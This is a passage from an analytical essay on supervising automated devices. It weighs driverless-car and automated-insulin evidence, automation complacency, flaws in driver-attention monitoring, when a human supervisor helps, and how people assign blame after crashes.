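The ratios are approximate because the figures come from different dates, and Teslarati puts the last ratio between 2.4 and 2.7. A manually driven Tesla with active safety features goes three times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle, so most of the sevenfold advantage comes from comparing newer cars and their drivers with everyone else. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one.

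Even the smaller ratio may not measure the software's own effect. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for European approval, that its fleet figures don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Drivers may switch FSD on when the road is easy. The engineer Philip Koopman makes the same complaint, among many others. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), he points out that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30. He concludes that the data are useless for judging whether FSD is safe.

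His verdict may be too harsh, but even perfect figures would be poor evidence for full automation, because they measure the car and its driver together. If FSD steers towards a cyclist and the driver pulls the wheel back, the figures show no collision. Tesla says in the same document that the driver's ability to take over contributes to the system's safety. Read that way, the figures support keeping a human on the loop.

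### Cars that people can buy

The strongest evidence concerns driverless taxis, while the cars people can buy need supervision. According to IIHS, Level 2 systems are widely available, but Level 3 cars, which let the driver stop watching under some conditions, are very rare.

UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that customers' Teslas may be able to drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of a taxi network that Tesla manages, and only in the areas the network covers. The date is uncertain, because Elon Musk said in July 2025 that unsupervised driving for personal use would be possible in some areas by the end of that year, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla, la guida (davvero) autonoma slitta al 2027* (2026).

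By the end of September 2026, Tesla's own taxis had driven nearly two million miles without supervision. Human drivers would average less than one serious-injury crash over that distance at the rate Waymo uses for them, so the distance is far too short to show whether the taxis have fewer such crashes. A privately owned car may also have dirtier cameras and worse tyres than one a company inspects regularly.

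For now, Sparrow and Howard's argument gives someone in Phoenix a reason to take a driverless taxi instead of driving, but it doesn't justify a Tesla owner watching a film at the wheel.

### Insulin without meal announcements

Automated insulin delivery is a useful second case because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. A sensor measures glucose, and software adjusts the dose from a pump every few minutes. Most systems need the user to announce meals, since injected insulin works more slowly than food raises glucose. A fully automatic system works without announcements and reacts when the sensor shows a rise. Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre.

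Automated insulin systems that rely on users to announce meals work well. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to such a system and 56 to a glucose sensor with an ordinary pump. The share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the first group and stayed at 59 per cent in the second.

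In smaller trials, fully automatic systems have also controlled glucose better than treatment without automation. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly and colleagues, 2023), 26 adults used such a system for eight weeks and their usual insulin treatment for another eight, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 66 per cent of the time with the system and 32 per cent without it. In a similar trial the same year, Boughton and colleagues studied 26 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes, whose glucose was in range 50 per cent of the time with a fully automatic system and 36 per cent with a pump and sensor.

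The 21-point gap between the 50 per cent and Brown's 71 doesn't show how much announcements add, because the patients were very different. *Simplified Meal Announcement Versus Precise Carbohydrate Counting in Adolescents with Type 1 Diabetes* (Petrovski and colleagues, 2023) is a fairer test of what the user contributes. In it, 34 adolescents used the same system for 12 weeks. Those who counted the carbohydrate in each meal spent 80 per cent of the time in range, and those who chose from preset amounts spent 74 per cent. The difference is about an hour and a half a day. Neither group used full automation, but the result shows that better information from the user can still help good software, because the pump can't detect what is on the plate.

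Full automation therefore looks better than what some patients manage themselves, but these trials don't show that it does better than a patient who reliably announces meals. A pump that didn't need announcements but could use them would suit both kinds of patient. The moral question also differs from the one about cars, because the patient bears nearly all the risk and so wrongs nobody if she gives up an hour and a half in range to stop counting carbohydrates at every meal.

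### Access and the freedom to delegate

Requiring a human to supervise the car excludes people who can't do so. A blind person can ride in a driverless taxi but can't supervise a Level 2 car. Sparrow and Howard list older people, people with disabilities, people without a licence and children among those who would travel more. They cite an estimate that the first three groups might increase total vehicle miles by up to 14 per cent. Even with that extra driving, total crashes would fall by almost two-thirds if driverless cars did all the driving and crashed at the rate in the IIHS study.

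Access is a strong reason to permit a device that is already safe enough, but it doesn't justify permitting a dangerous one. A man's need to visit his daughter doesn't entitle him to drive there with failing eyesight. Similarly, an owner with bad knees may need her robot mower more than her neighbours need theirs, but she is also less able to run outside and stop it, so she has particular reason to want one that stops by itself.

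The other argument is that adults may decide how to spend their own time. Someone who hires a gardener or an accountant doesn't approve each step, and few people think she is neglecting a duty. If she wants an assistant to buy her groceries without asking, requiring her to confirm every item seems overbearing. Mistakes will mostly cost her own money, and she can set a spending limit.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Sparrow and Howard's conclusion, though. Someone who values the freedom to hand over the driving will probably also value the freedom to keep driving, which Sparrow and Howard would take away. The two positions are consistent only if people may choose for themselves when the risk is mainly their own, and safety takes priority when the risk falls on others. People could then choose whether to let the grocery assistant decide for them, but would mostly not have that choice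 with the car.

### New victims and careful drivers

Automation can lower the average risk of injury while raising the risk for some people, as with the hypothetical mowers that spared owners but injured more bystanders. It passes Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's test only if it raises no group's risk. Waymo's figures are encouraging, with 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists, but they can't rule out a higher risk for some smaller group, such as people in wheelchairs.

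Careful drivers raise a harder problem. Sparrow and Howard note that a small number of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most. Suppose 10 reckless drivers have 60 crashes, or six each, and 90 careful drivers have 40, or about 0.44 each. If everyone switched to driverless cars that had 0.6 crashes each, the total would fall from 100 to 60. But a careful driver who switched would put other people at more risk than before, so by premise 1 she ought to keep driving.

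Sparrow and Howard reply that governments should count lives when they make decisions about public health, and that waiting for a car that beats the best driver would sacrifice many people to spare a few. They also expect cars to move quickly from beating the average driver to beating the best one. That prediction looks better now than it did in 2017, because a car with 82 per cent fewer crashes than average would have a crash rate of 0.18 in this example, well below the careful driver's 0.44. However, the example's numbers are invented, and Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far they drive.

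Defenders also complain of a double standard. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association says in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't address whether the cars are safer for cyclists.

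### The same fault in every car

A human driver's mistake usually affects one car, but Sparrow and Howard observe that all the cars running the same software have, in effect, the same driver. A bad update could therefore cause the same mistake across a whole city at once. CBT News mentions several recent Waymo recalls, which at least show that a fleet with a good average record can still have faults that need correcting across the fleet.

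Past crash rates can look excellent and still leave out the worst risk, a disastrous update. If such an update has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 59 per cent chance that five years will pass without one.

A defender of full automation can include the risk of a disastrous update in the calculation. Suppose the fleet prevents 100 injuries in an ordinary year, and a disastrous update would injure 500 people. If the chance of such an update is 10 per cent a year, it adds 50 expected injuries, and the fleet still prevents an expected 50 a year overall. The company can also correct a mistake in every car at once, while each new human driver has to learn from the beginning. It can send updates to a few cars first, keep the old version ready and stop the fleet if something goes wrong.

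These replies are strong if the company does those things. They also require people in the system again, because someone needs the authority to stop every car on a busy Friday evening, when doing so would cost the company a lot of money.

### Safe devices and the duty to answer

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist in a city where such taxis have prevented hundreds of injuries. Her family can accept that record and still ask why this taxi didn't stop. The city allowed the taxis for safety reasons, but those reasons don't determine who must explain this crash or pay for her care.

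Defenders can reply that a person behind the wheel wouldn't guarantee an explanation either. A driver may have no idea why the car turned, and it would be perverse to accept more injuries just to have someone to question. Sparrow and Howard hold the engineering team behind the software responsible for its accidents, ethically if not legally. That is too simple if the team took every reasonable care, because its members may then have to answer for an accident without being to blame for it.

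The reply works against anyone who wants a human in the taxi only so that someone can be held responsible afterwards. A law can make the company responsible for how the taxi drives, as Britain's does, without making the taxi less safe.

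## Whether an ordinary owner can supervise a device

The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. People can't have a duty to do what they can't do, so this duty is fair only if an ordinary person can do it even on a dull motorway after work, when the system hasn't made a mistake for months. The same is true for the owner who mows on *alert*, and for anyone else whose manual tells them to watch a machine.

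### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process industries, where a computer ran the plant and a human operator was there to step in when something went wrong. Designers often automated a process because they thought the operator was unreliable, then left that same operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate.

Failures are rare in an automated plant, so the operator mostly watches displays where nothing happens. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't do this effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log of the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

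Meanwhile, the operator's manual skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, and so does their knowledge of how the process behaves. But when the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later operators would never acquire. The same may happen to drivers. In *Dammit! Tesla’s Self-Driving Has Gotten Amazing*, a Tesla owner, pogueman, reports being rusty, though not dangerously so, when driving a rental car. Someone who learns to drive in a car that does most of the steering may not develop much skill in the first place.

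Somebody who has to take over in a hurry also has too little time to learn what is happening, and must act on very little information. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most operator training. Buyers of household devices usually get the least training for the most reliable devices, because a device that rarely fails seems to need none.

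Her half-hour limit comes from tasks with almost nothing to see, and a motorway offers more than that, so the limit isn't precise for drivers. But attention can also fade over months. Suppose a commuter makes 500 trips a year in a car that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trips. On average, the first mistake will come after two years, and on 999 trips out of 1,000 the commuter could look out of the side window without harm. Almost every trip therefore encourages automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who watch a machine that rarely fails.

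### Drivers who stop watching

The best evidence that this happens to ordinary owners comes from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, which lent people cars for a month and filmed them. Ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. After a month with the system, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020).

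Few drivers took both hands off the wheel at all, so the second figure sounds worse than it is. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) built on that study with three groups of ten, ten and nine drivers, and no group had both hands off the wheel for more than 0.7 per cent of its motorway driving. Drivers looked down at something and handled it much more often. For each second of video, analysts recorded whether the driver was holding a phone, eating, grooming or using the car's controls. All three groups did these things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted from the start, for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system.

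The third group also had the newest software, with more insistent reminders to hold the wheel. The researchers recruited this group for its heavy motorway driving, and its training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups heard more about its limits. With nine or ten people in a group, nobody can tell which of these changes mattered, or whether the reminders failed.

Later studies had similar results. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) recorded people in everyday driving and found that they tended to shift their attention away from the road when partial automation was on. In a separate survey, regular users of three partial automation systems said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than without it (CBT News, *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*).

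Most early research on partial driving automation used the first versions of these systems, often with drivers who were new to them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) gives this as the reason for a larger study of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The study will also examine whether people switch the system on because they are getting drowsy, which would mean they are relying on it when they are less able to supervise it.

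Distraction doesn't necessarily mean more crashes, since the software may make up for what the driver misses. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents crashes, though this doesn't show that it causes them. The vehicles were five to 11 years old, according to *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes*, and newer systems may do better. Still, if software and an attentive driver together caught more mistakes than a driver alone, some benefit should have appeared.

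### Whether attention monitoring helps

Carmakers have responded by building cars that monitor the driver. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people who had never used partial automation used Tesla's Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3 for a month. At the time, the system measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected too little force, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

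The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. In the seconds around each warning, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned from the warnings how long they could ignore the car and how to quiet it with a nudge, so the fall in escalations was not a sign of better supervision.

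Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, which should make inattention harder to miss. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the system after two fatal crashes in early 2024. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) records where one of the drivers was looking. He was driving at about 75 miles an hour at night on a motorway in San Antonio, towards a Honda stopped in his lane. In the last five seconds before the crash, his car covered about 167 metres. He looked at its touchscreen for four of those seconds in total and at the road for one, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked, and the driver of the Honda died.

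The system had warned him twice in the last half-minute, the second time eight seconds before the crash. But each glance at the road, however short, restarted the system's timer. By its standard he was attentive, and he told Ford afterwards that he had definitely been paying attention. Moments earlier, another driver, who was controlling her own speed, had changed lanes in time to miss the same Honda.

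In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone, so the crash is weak evidence about sober supervisors. It led investigators to test the camera. They sat a man in the same position with a phone on top of the steering wheel, and whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen.

Both faults have remedies. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already gives its top rating only if the system counts repeated short glances away from the road. But Motor1's *IIHS: Drivers 'More Likely To Multitask' When Using Advanced Driving Assists* reports that nearly all of 14 carmakers got poor ratings from IIHS for driver monitoring. Even a perfect eye tracker can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. NTSB separates deliberate misuse, such as texting, from the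 mind-wandering that comes from having too little to do. Better cameras can reduce misuse, which a driver can fairly be expected to avoid anyway, but she has much less control over mind-wandering.

### A few seconds to take over

A Level 3 system tells the driver when to take over, so the driver doesn't have to notice the problem alone. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long the handover takes when there is no emergency. They asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles an hour when they felt ready. The typical driver took about four and a half seconds, or about six after reading, and the slowest took nearly 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 190 metres in six seconds.

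Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, compared 129 studies and found that people took over sooner if the situation was urgent, if they weren't holding a phone, and if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. But taking the wheel quickly doesn't mean that a person understands the situation. Owners also rarely have the advantage of a recent takeover, and unlike volunteers in a simulator, who expect something to happen during the session, they may be facing the first failure in three years.

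Raffi Krikorian once ran Uber's self-driving-car division, where his team trained people to intervene when a test car made a mistake. *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026) recounts a Sunday drive through residential streets near San Francisco with his children in the back and his Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode. He had first used the system only on motorways, then tried it on a local road, and it worked well enough to become a habit. During a turn, the wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He took the wheel, and the car hit a wall. He had a concussion, and the children were unhurt.

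Krikorian had his hands on the wheel, and he knew the research better than almost any other buyer. He says drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally, and he had a fraction of a second. But his memory of the crash is hazy, and part of his account comes from his son. He doesn't claim to know what the system did or whether it caused the crash, and his own turn of the wheel could have contributed. The case shows that an expert can become complacent, but not how often supervision fails.

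Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway at Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and flashing lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the system was on at impact. NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026) presents the system's use as fact, but the highway patrol's post, which NDTV reproduces, attributes the claim to the driver.

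If the car's records show that the system was off, this was an ordinary case of falling asleep at the wheel. If they support the driver's account, the software failed to detect a brightly lit road closure, and the monitoring either failed to detect that he was asleep or failed to stop the car in time. Even then, the driver would have had a duty not to start or continue driving when he was that tired. But nobody can notice a failure while asleep, so a system that depends on supervision has to detect when the driver is no longer supervising.

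### When a supervisor does more good than harm

Even an alert supervisor makes mistakes, and some of them involve stopping a device that was doing the right thing. Let *e* be the share of the device's actions that are errors, *c* the share of those errors that the person catches, and *f* the share of correct actions that the person wrongly overrides. Let *w* be the harm of one device error divided by the harm of one wrong override. The person then does more good than harm only if

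e × c × w > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the harm per action that the person prevents, and the right side is the harm per action that the person adds. Suppose an owner catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of correct actions. The table shows the results over 10,000 actions as the device improves.

| Device's error rate | Errors | Errors caught | Correct actions overridden | *w* must exceed |
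|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 60 | 99 | 1.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 100 | 16.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 166.65 |

At the first error rate, supervision is worthwhile if a device error is at least about twice as bad as a wrong override. At the last error rate, a device error would have to be 167 times as bad, even if the owner is just as good at supervising. But the owner will probably be worse at it. If complacency cuts the share of errors caught to 20 per cent, the figure in the last row rises to 500.

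However, an owner who has stopped watching will also override fewer correct actions. If the owner overrides 1 in 10,000 of them, *w* only has to exceed 5, and the owner is probably doing a little good. But the benefit is tiny because the owner catches one error per 50,000 actions, so a manufacturer couldn't honestly count such a person as a safety measure.

Much depends on *w*, which differs between devices. If the mower's owner presses the stop button for no reason, some grass stays long for an hour, which is thousands of times less bad than a cut hand. She should have the button even if she will rarely use it well. In a car, most needless interventions are harmless taps on the brake, but a driver who grabs the wheel can cause a crash as bad as the one she was trying to prevent. For interventions like that, *w* is about 1. With the 60 per cent and 1 per cent above, the driver then helps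 only if more than one in 61 of the car's actions is an error, and nobody would sell a car with so high an error rate.

Shopping assistants usually have a low *w* too, because the owner can return most wrong purchases. The inequality also leaves out the owner's time. If she spends 30 seconds approving each purchase and the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 times, she spends more than eight hours on approvals for every mistake she catches.

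Supervision is much more practical if the device asks only when it is unsure. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in 100,000 actions and refers 1,000 actions to the owner, including half of the errors. The error rate among the actions she sees is now 5 per cent, so *w* has to exceed only about 0.32, and each mistake she catches takes her 17 minutes. She is also more likely to stay alert, because one question in 20 reveals a problem. Anticipatory oversight, in which the user decides in advance when the device should ask, is based on this arithmetic.

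But no one sees the other 50 errors, because the software gave those decisions high confidence scores. A mower might, for example, classify an arm as grass with 99 per cent confidence. Krikorian complains that his car gave no warning when it was confused, but perhaps its confidence score was too high to trigger one.

The inequality also treats all errors as equally harmful and equally easy to catch. If an owner catches the obvious mistakes but misses the dangerous ones, supervision helps less than one would expect from *c*. Nobody has published measurements of *c* or *f* for most household devices, so a company that tells buyers to supervise is usually guessing that their supervision will do more good than harm.

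### Experiments with people and software together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, software alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding software helped when people were better than the software, but when the software was better, adding people tended to make the results worse, as the inequality predicts if people overrule right answers nearly as readily as wrong ones.

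The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, which is what supervisors mostly do. But the participants usually saw the software's answer to each question, so the experiments didn't test whether they could stay alert for months. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023. Software has improved since then and now beats people at more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, adding a person should hurt more often.

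In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than the people without them. They often left out information the chatbot needed or failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models are now old, and the participants were consulting the software rather than supervising it, but they were ordinary members of the public.

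In Sweden, by contrast, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Software marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that most went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. This found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual two readings of every scan and reduced the reading work by 44 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms. The trial didn't test the software alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added, but it shows that specialists can work well with software when they can take their time and give most attention to the scans that need it.

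### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks policymakers have relied on human supervision without checking that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee software used by public bodies. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies call for, such as spotting the software's errors and overruling it at the right times. He also found that the policies create a false sense of protection, which makes it easier to adopt software that should have been rejected. The supervisor can then take the blame for a system they could hardly control, a position Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

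Green wants an agency to justify using the software at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed supervision works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. At present, a company can write "supervise at all times" in a manual and leave the owner to find out whether anyone can. Under Green's approach, the company would first have to have ordinary buyers supervise the device in the car or the garden for several months and count what they missed.

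His evidence is about officials, not households, and approving benefit claims is a different job from driving. But most of the differences make the objection stronger for households. An agency can train its staff, rotate them and audit their decisions, and its oversight still often fails.

### Time, information, authority and training

The usual reply is that supervision failed in these studies because the designers gave people an impossible job, and that better design can fix this. Bainbridge herself took this view. She recommended alarms, regular practice, displays that people can follow, and automatic systems that fail obviously. A supervisor needs enough time to act, enough information to judge, the authority to overrule the device, and training. A household buyer can have some of these, depending on the device.

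The manufacturer mostly decides how much time an owner has to respond. Bainbridge advised that if shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. A mower can stop beside a strange object and wait all afternoon for its owner, and an assistant can hold a purchase until the evening, so neither needs an owner with quick reactions. A car can't safely stop in its lane on a motorway. Pei's car did, and a lorry hit it. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge thought that the response had to be automatic and reliable, and that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. It is hard to see why a carmaker should be allowed to rely on a commuter to handle such failures instead.

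Owners can get useful information from a device that presents it well. An insulin pump can sound an alarm when glucose is falling and show the recent doses, which is enough for the wearer to decide whether to eat something. The pump can't easily show that the sensor is wrong, but she can check that with a finger-prick test. A driver can see the road but not what the car's software has detected, so she may learn that it has missed a stopped car only when her own car fails to slow down.

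An owner's main strength as a supervisor is her authority over the device. An employee who keeps stopping a machine may have to explain herself to a manager, while an owner can switch off her mower whenever she likes. But a device's design can discourage her from intervening. Some cars switch off their steering assistance as soon as the driver turns the wheel a little, so she learns to leave the wheel alone. Others allow small corrections. In a survey reported in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers of cars that allow corrections were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Survey answers may not match how people actually drive, but allowing small corrections is a sensible and inexpensive change.

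Training is the hardest to supply. The Volvo drivers had a one-to-one session of about 90 minutes, including a practice drive, which is more than most buyers can expect, and they still became distracted. *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026) is a pilot study for developing training that drivers will use, so persuading them to take it is also a problem. Practice is easier to arrange. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, and a car owner could likewise drive to work without automation every Friday. A pump user can keep an insulin pen in the fridge and remember how to calculate a dose.

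A control room can relieve its operators before their attention fades, but no device design can give a household extra people to take over. A woman driving home alone has no one to relieve her, and the wearer of an insulin pump has to sleep.

It is fair to require a buyer to answer questions that aren't urgent, review a week's purchases, put her phone away and stay sober. But after a car has driven itself perfectly for an hour, it isn't fair to require her to notice a mistake that leaves her two seconds to act.

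A carmaker could object that nobody forces an owner to use the system. If she can't supervise it for an hour, she can leave it off and drive. This argument is good against a driver who has dozed off with the system on and uses it again the next night. It is weaker against a new buyer, who will probably feel attentive until the moment her attention is needed, as the driver in San Antonio did. She has no good way to find out how quickly her attention fades except by using the system on a public road. Ford's cars were already sending the company records of when drivers looked away for too long. A company with such records could tell her before she bought the car how often people like her stop watching, and it could switch the system off when she stops watching.

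## Whom people and courts blame when a human was in the loop

If a driver stops watching the road and her car hits somebody, the public usually decides whom to blame before investigators find out what she could have done. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator may take the blame for an accident she had little control over, which protects the technology instead of the person.

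One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no gauge that showed the water level directly. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began. But less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error.

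In aviation, the rules themselves can put the blame on the pilot. According to Elish, an American autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be at fault. A mower company could do the same with the *ask* setting by defining the mower as working correctly whenever the owner has approved the run. It could then blame every injury on careless approval.

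Elish argues that the operators at Three Mile Island took more of the blame than their control over the plant justified, not that they were blameless. They did make the accident worse. She relies on a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, so she can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, in which the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients overdoses and the New York Times blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

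Her concept raises a doubt about every device that asks for a person's approval or attention. Involving a person may ensure that somebody is properly responsible for what the device does, or it may only give everyone somebody to blame. Experiments can help distinguish these possibilities because researchers can keep the accident the same and vary who was in control.

### When the driver and the car both fail

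Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five such studies in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. American participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to monitor the first and correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course, but the second driver steered into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second did nothing. Participants rated, on scales up to 100, how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

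When only one driver had made a mistake, participants gave that driver much higher blame ratings than the other, by about 64 points in the first study, whether it was a human or a machine. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives these averages for the 786 participants in the first study.

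| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants blamed the human about equally whether the partner was a human or a machine. They blamed the machine 10 to 15 points less when its partner was a human instead of another machine, although it made the same mistake. The machine's blame therefore fell without shifting to the human, contrary to what Elish's metaphor suggests. A carmaker benefits from this as much as it would if the human had absorbed the blame.

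The size of the effect varied widely between studies. When both drivers were at fault, the human's rating was about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale in the first two studies. The gap was about 11 points in the fourth study, where the stories looked like newspaper articles, and less than three in the fifth, which had a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. That small gap went in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups. The third study, where the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five, also produced a small gap, though Awad and colleagues reported no effect for it in the 2018 version. People probably blame the human more when both fail, but perhaps only slightly.

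The researchers can't explain the gap. Participants rated the human and the machine as about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine aren't the reason.

People also gave the passenger of a fully automated car a blame rating of about 30, even though she had no part in the driving. They may have thought she accepted some responsibility by getting in. But they gave the makers of an ordinary car a rating of 36 when its human driver failed to swerve, so perhaps asking people how much blame someone deserves prompts them to assign at least some.

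Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when both the driver and the car have failed, which would give the companies too little reason to improve their cars. They suggest federal safety rules may be needed. The jury that found against Tesla in the case described below seems to have been less lenient than they feared.

### Drivers with little chance to react

A careful judge would ask whether the driver could have prevented the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters to the public. They recruited 250 licensed drivers and analysed 238 answers.

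Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car had been driving itself without trouble for a long time. The car met a situation it couldn't handle and asked Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn didn't, and the car crashed. In one story, Robyn had been paying full attention. In the others, Robyn had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

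Participants understood that Robyn, the driver, was less aware of the road when distracted and less able to prevent the crash. But those who thought Robyn less able didn't hold Robyn less responsible, and they didn't shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. Participants held Robyn about equally responsible whether Robyn had been daydreaming or had chosen to read the news. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility rating was about 56 points below Robyn's on a 100-point scale, and the car's was about 65 points below.

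When asked for their reasons, many participants said Robyn had accepted the duty to supervise by buying or driving such a car, or that the manual explained what to do. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react gave Robyn less of the responsibility.

Beckers and colleagues think people should hold a driver responsible only as far as she could control the car, so they see a mismatch between Robyn's control and the blame she received. But if Robyn couldn't brake in time because she was reading the news, her reduced ability was her own doing and a poor excuse. The blame is harder to defend when her mind wandered, since a driver has much less control over that, and hardest to defend when she was paying full attention. In that case, people held her somewhat less responsible than when she was distracted, but still far more responsible than the manufacturer, even though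 she had done what the manual asked until the car suddenly stopped driving itself.

Half the participants were 25 or younger, and 201 of the original 250 had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. Nobody told them about the research showing how badly people supervise machines, so their answers may reflect ignorance of it more than a settled view about fairness. The experiment would be worth repeating with people who have first read a page about that research.

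Beckers and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people shifted the blame to the car or its manufacturer when the driver could not override the car. People may therefore still blame a driver who had a steering wheel but no time to use it.

### An assistant that only gives warnings

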